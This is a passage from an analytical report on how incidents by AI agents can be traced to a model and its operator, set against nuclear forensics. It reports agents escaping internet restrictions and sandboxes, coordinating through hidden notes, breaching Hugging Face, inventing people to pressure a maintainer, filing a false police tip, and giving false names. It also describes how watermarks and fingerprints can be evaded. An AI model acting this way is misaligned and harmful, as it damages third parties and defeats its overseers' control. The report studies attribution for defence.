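OpenAI later traced the agents' behaviour back to early May. On 8 May, an agent in training received a task that it could not complete without internet access, and tried to break through the restriction on that access. A few days later, agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

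Two more warnings came before the attack. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity that responders traced to the same kind of test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

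This makes it hard to say whether OpenAI knew. Some employees saw agents break the rules in May, and others investigated them in June and July. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the agents' communication, and the company did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. A foreign government that obtained the June alert could reasonably suspect that the company had let the attack happen.

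In May, agents in other training runs had used exposed Hugging Face credentials and created a project on the site. An investigator who found those traces in July might have taken them for reconnaissance and inferred that the July intrusion had been planned for two months. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity was connected to the intrusion.

### If the model had been Chinese

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, wrote that the same attack by a Chinese company's model "would be an international crisis."

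The intrusion could have started a dispute between the United States and China if the server name in Hugging Face's evidence had belonged to a company in Beijing. The agents took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, which looks like espionage from the outside. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July. US officials would have had a Chinese address, stolen source code and an AI attacker, and the Chinese company would have sincerely denied everything. If the company had then changed its story on 20 July and blamed a test that had gone wrong, many people in Washington would have taken this for an excuse.

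OpenAI could contact Hugging Face directly, and the two companies were soon investigating together. The phone call that solved the case might not have happened if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company. After finding American credentials in its agents' files, that company might have needed its government's permission to call the victim, and its lawyers might have advised against calling.

"Crisis" may still be too strong. States tolerate a lot of espionage, and the intrusion hurt nobody. The players in RAND's exercise who saw a Chinese cyberattack as an act of war were responding to 26 deaths. An incident on the scale of Hugging Face would more realistically lead to a public accusation or sanctions, though either would make it harder to get the other side's logs.

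Schneier also asked why the United States was not prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, its main anti-hacking law, and compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said on 21 July that the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The transcripts later supported this judgement, but it was generous to make it one day after learning who was responsible, and a Chinese company probably would not have received the same benefit of the doubt.

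In the real incident, a US model attacked an American company, which then defended itself with a Chinese model (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), so the conflict did not follow national lines.

### When the operator notices first

Two other cases from the same month show that attribution is much easier when the operator is monitoring the agents, and can take a long time otherwise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the first in its *Incident Report* (2026). Between 25 and 28 July, some agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

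In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public also suspected that the code was malicious. But neither would have had much reason to connect the invented people to a British government laboratory. The agent had also used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

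That same activity was conspicuous to AISI, whose security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor on the morning of 28 July. The staff running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then, the behaviour had gone on for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

The second case took about two months to come to light. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that in July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site had marked the tip as spam. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. They had only a single message that looked like ordinary spam, whereas Hugging Face had thousands of actions that could help it recognise an AI agent. When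 an agent does only one harmful thing, the victim may have no reason to ask whether an AI was involved.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

When the operator is hiding, the company that provides the model may be the one to notice the attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which hackers used Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic knew from the start that its own model was involved, but it had to find out who the customers were.

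Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days working out the extent of the hacking campaign while closing accounts and notifying victims. It published its findings in November. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that the company attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and automated 80–90% of the work.

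Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, and others objected that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that other defenders can search for in their own systems. Anthropic also did not publish its basis for linking a set of customer accounts to the Chinese state. Some people also doubted that an AI model could do so much of a hacker's job. The events of July 2026 have largely settled that doubt, but they have not resolved the objection about evidence.

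Nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the evidence justified "high confidence", although the company may well have been right and may have had good reasons for keeping its methods to itself. This did not matter for closing the accounts, which Anthropic could do whoever the hackers worked for. But an unexplained judgement would be a poor basis for sanctions against China unless Anthropic had shown a government much more than it showed the public.

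OpenAI could settle who was responsible for the Hugging Face incident by examining its own tests. In the campaign, Anthropic could see from its records what its customers had typed, but the claim that they were working for a state depended on facts about people outside the company.

### A Chinese model in American hands

An incident in August 2026 slightly resembled Schneier's hypothetical but was much less dramatic. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had broken out of a cybersecurity test environment. Frontier Security, an American research company, had run the test with free software from AISI. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, the model reached the code-hosting site GitHub and looked up answers there, but did not attack anyone.

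This case required no tracing, because Frontier had chosen the model and was watching it. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites it as a sign that escaping containment is not only an American problem. That is a fair point about how models behave, although all of these reports rely on Frontier's account. Attributing the incident to China would be misleading, because no Chinese organisation was running the model.

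If Kimi K3 had gone on to attack a hospital, investigators who recognised the model would have been led to its developer, Moonshot, in China, while those who traced the network connection would have been led to Frontier in the United States. Both traces would have been correct, but only Frontier could have switched the model off or said what it had been told to do. Moonshot might have been unable to help, because the model is publicly available.

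### What identified the source

| Case | Who noticed first | What identified the source | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic, the model's provider | Activity on Anthropic's own service; the evidence for a link to the Chinese state is not public | About ten days to map the campaign |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, the victim | Credentials, a server name and a storage account that matched OpenAI's findings | Eleven days from the first recovered action |
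| AISI test, July 2026 | AISI, the operator, for the source; outsiders had separately spotted malicious code | AISI's monitoring and its records of the test | Up to three days, then minutes after the alert |
| Philadelphia police tip, July 2026 | Anthropic, the operator | Anthropic's own investigation | About two months |
| Kimi K3, reported August 2026 | Frontier Security, the operator | Frontier had chosen the model | None |

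In every case, identification depended on records held by the company or agency that ran the agent or provided the model. Hugging Face came closest to tracing an attack from the outside. It might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI through the server name, but OpenAI contacted it first.

The sample is skewed because cases like these mostly become public when an operator or provider finds and discloses them. If an operator never noticed what its agent had done, or noticed and kept quiet, the victim would probably have recorded an ordinary hack or, as in Philadelphia, spam.

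## What can tie an action to a particular AI system and its owner?

Governments cannot count on an operator to notice what its agent has done and admit it. On the hypothetical morning, investigators might have only the traces inside the failed power stations, such as the intruder's commands, their timing, and perhaps a message or a piece of code. Researchers have published several methods for linking such traces to an AI system, a company or a customer. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how long each method would take if everyone who holds the data cooperates.

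| Evidence | What it could help to establish | Who holds the data | Likely delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pace, volume and style of the actions | Whether an AI agent was acting | The victim | Minutes to hours |
| Watermark in text or code | Whether a particular company's model wrote it | The victim has the text, and the company usually has the key | Minutes to hours |
| Model fingerprint | Which model was acting, and whether several attacks used the same one | The victim, and researchers with samples from known models | Hours, or days if nobody has collected samples |
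| Provider's usage log | Which account was behind the attack, what its owner asked for, and whether other attacks came from it | The company that hosts the model | Hours, once someone asks the right company |
| Agent identifier | Who answers for the agent, and whether it acted elsewhere | Whoever issued the identifier, and the services that recorded it | Minutes, where such a scheme exists |
| Data-centre record | Who rented the machines | The data-centre or cloud company | Hours to days |

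Only the usage log is likely to reveal much about whether anyone intended the result, because it can contain the operator's instructions.

### Was it an agent?

Speed and volume are the easiest signs to check because the victim's own logs record them. The agents at Hugging Face took more than 160 actions an hour for four and a half days, which no single person could do. But ordinary software can act much faster. The Slammer worm, which used no AI, reached most of its targets within ten minutes. High speed is therefore good evidence against a single person working by hand, but it does little to distinguish an AI agent from a conventional program.

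*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) found the same weakness on a mock shopping website, where people, scripted bots and AI agents looked for products. Four classifiers used 40 features that the site could record during a visit. Each recognised all 24 human visits in the test and made mistakes only between bots and agents. The sample is small, and browsing a shop is unlike intruding into a control system. After an attack on a power station, the distinction between bots and agents matters most, because conventional malware is the obvious alternative to an agent.

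The evidence is stronger if the intruder reads the replies it gets and adapts to them. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent that sent an empty request to a server, which refused it and explained in English what was missing. Two seconds later, the agent sent a complete request. A simple script could not have understood the explanation, and a person could hardly have answered so fast. One such exchange doesn't prove much, but hundreds in a log would be hard to explain without an AI agent.

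Investigators would have to look for these signs case by case. Egan and Nie (2026) warn in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack relied on new AI capabilities or conventional methods.

### Watermarks in text and code

If the intruder left a message, a watermark might reveal which company's model wrote it. This kind of watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. When several next words would be acceptable, the model slightly favours those picked out by a secret key. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can use a detector to count the favoured words and judge whether the model wrote the passage.

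Watermarks are now common. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make their systems' output detectable as AI-generated. About 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on the subject by then, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). Anthropic says every Claude model released after that date watermarks all its text. Google has used the underlying method, SynthID-Text, in Gemini since 2024.

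Short messages are hard to test because the detector needs enough words to count. The watermark is also weaker where a model has few acceptable word choices, as in short factual answers and code. Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models and found that detection on code was close to chance.

Most of what an agent leaves behind is commands and other structured records, rather than prose or finished programs. *TRACE* (2026) points out that software translates the model's output into these records, and that most of the words that carried the watermark are lost in the process. The investigators at the power station might have thousands of commands but nothing they can run the watermark detector on.

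Watermarks made for code do much better. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) tested one on solutions that GPT-4.1 wrote to 250 programming problems. The success rate was between 95.6% and 100% after most kinds of structural change to the programs, and 78.8% in the worst case. Longer programs gave better results. Such a watermark would help investigators only if the company whose model wrote the malicious code had marked it.

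A positive result is weaker evidence the more often the detector flags unmarked text. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 5.4% for one SynthID configuration, which also returned "uncertain" in 80% of cases. Better calibration is possible. *TextSeal* (2026) tested its detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages and found that the false-positive rate stayed within the stated limit. But Nemecek and colleagues note that no company has published the calibration of a detector it uses, so a government could not say how strong a match from one of those detectors was.

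An investigator would have to trust the company to run the watermark test, because the key is secret. *DHMark* (2026) describes a watermark that outsiders could check with a public key. It produced no false matches, but with only 30 prompts per setting this is weak evidence, because a detector that was wrong 5% of the time would get through 30 tests without an error about one time in five.

Even a correct match may reveal little about the author. Anthropic acknowledges that text written by a person and edited by Claude also carries the mark. The company says the mark contains no identifying information and cannot be traced to a customer. A provider could in principle give each customer a different key, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

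### Model fingerprints

Model fingerprinting compares a system's outputs with those of known models to find the closest match. Investigators do not need the developer's cooperation if they can get samples from its model.

The best results in identifying the model behind an agent come from asking the agent questions. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) gives agents a multiple-choice quiz where a website would normally check that its visitor is human. The questions have no right answer, but models have stable preferences. Asked to pick a colour of the rainbow, two models chose red in all 20 trials and two others chose blue in all 20. With ten questions, the method identified 25 models with 99% accuracy. In a more realistic test, with seven models running in four widely used agent programs, it was right 94.1% of the time after ten answers and 99.7% after thirty.

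Investigators can't question an agent that has already finished its attack, so Pasquini and colleagues set up decoy servers in advance. Before it could collect some fake credentials, an intruding agent had to state which model it was and write short explanations of what it was doing. The researchers picked the right model from a panel of 15 in 90–92% of runs. A separate test covered harnesses, the software around a model that supplies its tools and carries out its commands. The researchers picked the right harness from a set of four in 92% of runs.

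The high figure for models depends mostly on agents stating their own names. Accuracy from writing style alone was between 36% and 54%. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs, and identification by stated name fell from 95% to 8%. Identification by style fell only from 81% to 77%, but this was an easier test with six models.

Agents also gave false names without being told to, in about a third of runs. On one decoy server, 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same retired version of Claude. A log entry in which an agent calls itself Claude is therefore poor evidence that Claude was involved, let alone Anthropic. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, describes a hypothetical intruder that leaves such an entry, and treats a mistake or misuse by a customer as a more likely explanation than an order from the developer.

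The commands an agent ran would be the most useful thing to fingerprint at a power station. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier system, Trace, that used such commands to identify the right model family in 98% of sessions. But Trace was choosing among only seven models in one attack scenario, and it had already been given examples from the same conditions. A real investigation would involve many more candidates.

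### A 1% error rate and 200 candidates

Suppose a fingerprint test wrongly matches 1% of the models it should reject, and investigators run it against 200 candidate models. They can expect about two false matches (200 × 0.01 = 2). If the test also finds the right model, they will have about three suspects and no way to tell from the test alone which is the right one. If the right model is not among the candidates, every match is wrong, but there is still about an 87% chance of getting at least one, assuming that the errors are independent.

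An official who hears only that a test is "99% accurate" could easily accuse the wrong company. The test is much more useful once other evidence has ruled out most candidates. With two left instead of 200, investigators would expect 0.02 false matches.

The error rate can be well above 1% when many models are compared. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared very short outputs from 165 models. When the method was set so that the rates of false matches and missed matches were equal, both were 7.3%. At that rate, a search through all 165 models would produce about twelve false matches. The method placed a model in the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

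A model that nobody has sampled can also be mistaken for a known one. Yan and colleagues kept samples of 20 models and tested their method on five others. At a setting meant to reject only 1% of known models by mistake, about one unknown model in five was misidentified as a known one. A stricter setting reduced this to 5.5%, but it also reduced the share of known models identified correctly from 98.6% to 89.8%. This would have mattered at Hugging Face, where the main attacker was an unreleased model that no outsider could have sampled.

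Investigators who capture a copy of the model, as RAND's players wanted to, can compare its internal workings directly with those of another model. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes REEF, a method that uses this comparison to test whether one model derives from another. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), methods that examine a model's internal workings are considerably more reliable than those that use only its outputs. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) cautions that similar behaviour does not establish that two models have the same weights.

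### From the model to whoever ran it

Even if the fingerprint is right and the intruder was Claude, investigators still need to find the person or organisation that ran it, because millions of people can use Claude.

A company that hosts a model receives every request an agent makes to that model, and can record the text, the time and the customer's account. But it does not see what the agent does to the outside world, which is all the victim sees. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting the company's logs to what the victim sees through text that the agent reads. An authority such as a police force places a distinctive phrase where the agent will come across it, then asks providers to search their logs from the following minutes for that phrase.

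This works very well against an operator who is not trying to hide. In the experiments, the search found every unique reference code that reached the model. An operator who expects the search could rewrite incoming text, so Chocron and colleagues also tested combinations of ordinary features, such as the subject and tone of a conversation. When operators did not try to evade the search, they found 96–97% of the marked sessions. The false-match rate was 1.5% for conversations, 3.6% for hacking sessions and 10.6% for web pages. Operators who knew about the scheme could evade it more often, but their agents then performed somewhat worse.

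The web and conversation tests used large samples, but the hacking figure is based on only 150 unmarked sessions, and none of the tests used a real provider's logs. If a provider had a million conversations under way, a false-match rate of 1.5% would wrongly flag about 15,000 of them. A stricter version of the test had a rate of 0.2%, which would still wrongly flag about 2,000, and it found only 79% of marked conversations. So Chocron and colleagues treat the result as a list of leads for staff to review. A unique code is far better if the agent's operator has left it intact.

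The search also works after the fact, because any string the agent read can serve as the code if it is long and unusual enough. An error message from the failed plant might work, as long as the provider has kept its logs and nobody else's agent read the same message.

An account does not always lead to a person, though. Lawfare describes "transfer stations", resellers that pass Chinese users' requests to Anthropic and disguise where they come from. Anthropic's log would show the reseller's account, so investigators would need the reseller's own records to find the user. Some resellers evidently keep such records, since they sell Chinese model developers their customers' requests and the answers.

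Agent identifiers would make much of this searching unnecessary. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes IDs that could link an agent's actions across services and link any agents it creates back to it. Existing login tokens cannot do either. If five countries found the same ID in their logs, they would have evidence within minutes that their failures were connected. But someone could steal an ID or use it to target a particular agent and its user for attack.

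No accuracy figure is available for identifiers yet. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to say whether such schemes would work at scale. They will probably be most useful for accidents, because honest companies have reason to label their agents and services can refuse agents without an ID. They will probably be less useful for deliberate attacks, since someone breaking into a power station does not need the station to accept an ID.

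If the operator avoided model providers, investigators may still be able to trace them through rented computers. A data-centre company normally knows who rented which computers, when, and how they paid. Investigators with a network address from the victim's logs can ask the company who was using it at the time. But the address may belong to the computer that ran the agent's tools, while the model ran in another data centre or another country. It may also belong to a bystander, like the Modal Labs customer in the Hugging Face case. Rental records do not usually show what a customer's software was doing, so they are best used to check a suspicion that investigators already have. There seem to be no published tests of how accurately these records identify the source of an attack.

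### When the evidence points to the wrong party

When an operator runs an open-weight model on private machines, no provider has a log of its use, so even a correct fingerprint identifies only the model's developer. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their protocol. But many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which do have logs.

When a model has been modified, it is hard to be sure even who developed it. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model and release it under another name, and the result may still resemble the original. *One Token Is Enough* found that one company's flagship service, sold as its own model, was indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. Distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, can also make two models alike. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that the US government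 has committed to countering Chinese use of this technique against American companies. Pasquini and colleagues suspect that distillation may be one reason so many models introduce themselves as Claude. If a distilled Chinese model attacked a European power station, its fingerprint might point to the American company whose model it had learned from.

A stolen model is worse, because the fingerprint correctly identifies the developer whose model was stolen, rather than the thief. If a criminal group copied an American laboratory's unreleased model and used it against a Chinese port, Chinese investigators might find that the behaviour matched only that laboratory's products. The laboratory would search its logs, find nothing and truthfully deny responsibility, but it would have little evidence for its denial unless it had noticed the theft.

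Several models may also act together. OpenAI found that two of its models had taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If one company's model planned an attack and another company's model carried out the commands, the fingerprint in the victim's logs might match only the second model, and each company's logs would record only part of the attack. Investigators who stopped at the first good match would miss the other company.

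Any of these signs could also be a false flag, so a match needs support from records that the attacker could not have reached.

### Searching logs across companies and borders

A government that does not know which model was involved has to ask every provider. Chocron and colleagues would let an authorised body send the same search to all participating companies. Each company would search its own logs and examine any matches, then could either act on them or return them to the authority. This partly answers the privacy objection, because the authority never sees unrelated conversations. A false match could still expose an innocent customer, so the proposal calls for recording every request and having the company review each match before anyone acts on it.

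Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for companies. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes that only commercial firms hold some of the relevant evidence, and they might not share it. Egan and Nie recognise that firms fear lawsuits or regulatory action if they come forward, and recommend long-term legal protection for companies that share information about threats. The existing protection under US law was due to lapse in September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

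They also propose an AI Security Review Board that could compel companies to hand over evidence. It is modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no subpoena power and brought together officials and company experts to investigate major incidents until the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025. The new board would have full-time members and publish its findings, so it could settle disputes that a company's own account leaves open. But it would be far too slow for the first day of a crisis. Even the US law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure, which is supposed to provide rapid warning, gives operators 72 hours to report.

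Faster searches would still depend on the honesty of whoever holds the logs. *TRACE* warns that a reseller might be able to edit the records that investigators want to check. Companies can protect records with cryptographic audit logs, in which a chain of digital seals makes later changes detectable. According to *TrajMark* (2026), these logs provide strong protection where a trusted party does the logging. They cannot prove that the party recorded everything, and Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider is honest.

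That assumption is hardest to make between rival states. Egan and Nie write that the US government has no insight into how Chinese companies develop their models and no ability to cooperate with them. If Washington nevertheless asked a Chinese provider to search its logs for an error message from a failed American power station, the request would reveal which system had failed and what the intruder had read there. If Chinese intelligence was behind the attack, it might learn how far the investigation had got. A random reference code, planted where the agent would read it next, would reveal much less, but only an agent that was still active could pick it up.

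## How fast can nuclear forensics identify a source?

After a nuclear explosion or a reactor accident, investigators can often start without asking a rival country for its records, because wind carries some of the radioactive debris across the border. Nuclear forensics is the analysis of this debris, or of radioactive material that police have seized, to find out what it is and where it came from. Governments have practised it for more than seventy years, but the published times for getting an answer still range from under an hour to several months, depending on the question.

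### From a detection to a source

The first sign may be a flash, a seismic wave or an odd reading at a radiation monitor. Aircraft then draw air through filters that catch radioactive dust, while teams on the ground collect fallout. Laboratories measure the isotopes in the samples. Isotopes are forms of one element whose atoms differ in mass, and their proportions reflect how a plant produced the material. For example, natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, so a sample with 90% must have passed through an enrichment plant.

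Investigators can also use some proportions to date the material. Purifying plutonium removes the products of earlier radioactive decay, which then build up again at a known rate. Half of the plutonium-241 in a sample turns into americium-241 about every 14 years. If the sample contains equal numbers of both atoms, it was last purified roughly 14 years ago, and investigators can rule out any plant that closed before then.

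To trace the material to its owner, investigators need a collection of samples and records from known reactors, plants and weapons tests. Even a partial collection is useful, because a mismatch can clear a country when the true source is missing from it. If the debris has drifted a long way, meteorologists also run weather models backwards to find out where it started.

In 2008, a working group that included several former weapons scientists published approximate times for these stages after an explosion, in the American Physical Society and AAAS's *Nuclear Forensics*. (AAAS is the American Association for the Advancement of Science.)

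| Question | Published time | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the explosion nuclear? | An hour or less | Visual, seismic and radiation readings |
| Did the bomb use uranium or plutonium? | Hours to days | Possibly measurements in the field |
| What was the isotope mix, and does it match a known test? | Several days after samples reach a laboratory | Laboratory analysis and comparison with records |
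| How old is the material, and how did someone make it? | A week to months | Repeated rounds of analysis |
| What was the design of the bomb? | Weeks to months | Reconstruction from the debris |

These answers do not identify who was responsible. In the United States, the laboratories pass their results to an Attribution Assessment Group, which combines them with intelligence and police evidence. The working group warned that political leaders would face days to months of uncertainty, and that investigators would probably have to revise some early findings.

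Seized material is easier to work with. Portable instruments can show on the spot whether it is a hospital radiation source, reactor waste or something usable in a weapon. Laboratories need a few days to measure its enrichment, and a week to a month to work out its age and possible origin.

The Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group, a network of scientists, police and officials from more than 55 countries and multinational organisations, rehearses this work. In its latest exercise, which ended in May 2026, 27 laboratories examined four uranium-bearing materials from two fictional crime scenes. Participants could also examine ordinary evidence such as fingerprints and shell casings. The laboratories had to report after 24 hours, one week and two months, according to PNNL (2026), the US government laboratory that helps to run the series. These deadlines do not show how often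 a laboratory had the right answer by then.

The public record is vaguer for explosions. The US National Research Council's study *Nuclear Forensics* (2010) found that analysis after a detonation took "longer than is desired". Even that pace came from exercises in which the laboratories had advance notice and fairly good data. Some of the quick methods scientists used during the weapons-testing era would break modern safety rules.

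By 2021, the timeline had improved, partly because laboratories had found tasks they could do at the same time. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) reports this improvement, but its public version doesn't give the hours or days involved. It identifies several causes of delay and error. Collection teams use models of the fallout plume to decide where to sample, but these models are least reliable just after the explosion, and poor samples weaken every later step. Laboratories also calculated and expressed uncertainty in different ways, so a minister could have trouble comparing their findings.

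The study committee heard two views on speed. Leaders will make some decisions quickly and want the best available answer, even if it is preliminary. Police and intelligence agencies respond that established procedures exist to prevent mistakes, which matter most when the stakes are highest. The National Academies recommended telling leaders in advance how long a thorough analysis takes, doing the most informative tests first, and stating the uncertainty of each result. These recommendations are sensible, but they don't address what a president should do if the first result is wrong and the second arrives a week later.

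### The first Soviet test, 1949

The Soviet Union secretly exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. On 3 September, an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive dust on its filters. This was the 112th alert from the US detection system, according to Burr (2009), an edited collection of declassified documents. The previous 111 were false alarms caused by earthquakes and other natural events.

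The Air Force therefore spent more than two weeks checking. It sent up more aircraft and had Tracerlab, a private company, and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory analyse the dust. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) describes how the US Navy found traces of the explosion in rainwater. The US also warned Britain that the radioactive air would pass north of Scotland, and British aircraft went up to take their own samples. Britain's next routine flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed the evidence.

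By 19 September, Air Force analysts had concluded that the Soviet Union had tested a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, 25 days after the test and 20 days after the first sample. The announcement did not include the evidence or the date of the test.

The Soviet Union was easy to identify as the source, since no other rival of the United States was close to having a bomb. The physical evidence mattered because it overturned a firm expectation about when the Soviets would get one. On 20 September, analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) who were out of touch with the investigation repeated their estimate that this would most probably happen in mid-1953.

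### The Vela flash, 1979

Thirty years later, the US detection system was much better, but the answer it produced was much worse. On 22 September 1979, one of the US Vela satellites, which watched for nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa. A nuclear fireball in the atmosphere flashes briefly, dims as its shock wave hides it, and then brightens again. Vela satellites had recorded this pattern 41 times before, and other evidence had confirmed a nuclear test each time.

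This time, aircraft searched for debris and found none. The readings from the satellite's two light sensors also differed in an unusual way. In 1980, a White House panel of scientists concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion and suggested that a tiny meteoroid might have struck the satellite. Other government scientists disagreed, partly because underwater microphones had picked up a sound consistent with an explosion. In 2018, Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that this sound and radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep were evidence of a nuclear test.

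Many specialists now suspect Israel, perhaps with South African help, but no government has admitted to a test. The satellite's perfect record was a good reason to take the alarm seriously, but without debris, investigators could not answer even the first question in the table, which is supposed to take an hour.

### Chernobyl, 1986

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, at about 7:30 a.m., an employee's shoes set off radiation detectors at the Forsmark nuclear power plant in Sweden. The managers could not find the source, and after about an hour they raised the alert level and sent about 800 people away from the plant, according to the Kyiv Post.

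Forsmark's staff responded as if their own reactor might be leaking, although their instruments showed no sign of an accident. This was the reverse of OpenAI's first reaction in July 2026, when it wrote to Hugging Face as a possible victim. Evidence soon ruled out Forsmark as the source. *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident* (Snihs, 1986) describes contamination on workers arriving at the plant, on cars, on the ground and in puddles, which suggested that it had come from outside. High readings elsewhere in Sweden and in Finland confirmed this, and the wind had been blowing from the south-east, the direction of the Soviet Union.

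Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. The Soviet Union confirmed the explosions that evening, according to the Geological Survey of Sweden's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*. The admission came roughly half a day after the discovery of a contaminated shoe and almost three days after the explosion. Later that year, governments agreed on a convention that requires states to report such accidents promptly.

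The Swedes needed only enough evidence to ask Moscow a question that it could not plausibly dismiss, not proof of which reactor had exploded. Other countries were already collecting the same evidence. With a reactor burning and the cloud growing, the Soviet government also had little to gain from further denial.

### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

Russia reacted differently in 2017, after stations across most of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission. The amounts were too small to endanger the public, and no country had reported an accident. France's radiation protection institute, IRSN, looked for the source by inverse modelling, which means working out what release would best explain the measurements.

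For each possible site, a weather model calculates how much one unit of material released there would add to the reading at each station. Analysts then choose the release amount that makes the predicted readings fit the real ones most closely, commonly by minimising the sum of the squared differences. Suppose two stations measured 20 and 10. One unit from site A would add 2 at the first station and 1 at the second, so a release of 10 units would produce exactly those readings. One unit from site B would add 1 and 2, and its best fit, 8 units, would produce readings of 8 and 16. Site A is therefore the better candidate. Real calculations involve many stations and release times, and the weather model also has errors.

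*Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium* reports that the method quickly identified the southern Urals as the most likely origin, although the starting date remained uncertain. However, a commission of inquiry concluded at its second meeting, on 11 April 2018, that there were not enough data to verify any hypothesis (The Watchers, 2019).

In *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019) tried to identify the source of the ruthenium. They assembled about 1,300 measurements, which came from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. They ruled out a crashed satellite. They also ruled out Romania despite high readings there, so anyone relying on the strongest signal alone might have accused the wrong country.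 The data suggested a plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel, possibly the Mayak complex.

Mayak had been trying to make a radioactive source for a particle-physics experiment, and a failure in that work likely caused the cloud, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019). Mayak and Russian officials denied responsibility. Inverse's *Origin of Mysterious Radioactive Cloud Over Europe Finally Traced to Source* reports that Russia first denied and then acknowledged a surge of radiation in the area, but rejected any link to the cloud.

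Russia did not admit to being the source, even though the evidence was much more extensive than Sweden's had been on the day of the Chernobyl alarm. It had no visible disaster to explain and little reason to fear punishment over a cloud that had hurt nobody in other countries. Good technical attribution can persuade other scientists without changing what the accused government says.

### Could a state give terrorists a bomb and escape blame?

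A government might try to avoid retaliation by having a terrorist group deliver its bomb. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) argues that this would not work, because investigators would find the group and then its sponsor.

Lieber and Press support the first step with the record of ordinary terrorism. Investigators traced 73% of high-casualty attacks to the perpetrators, and 97% of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. Attribution becomes more likely as the death toll rises, which Lieber and Press explain by saying that governments search harder. They expect the effort after a nuclear attack to be unprecedented.

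The second step depends on the list of suspects being short. Few countries sponsor terrorism, and few groups have more than one or two sponsors. In 2013, Lieber and Press counted only one sponsor, Pakistan, that had a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one. A state would also want to give its bomb to a group it knew well, which would make the connection easier to find.

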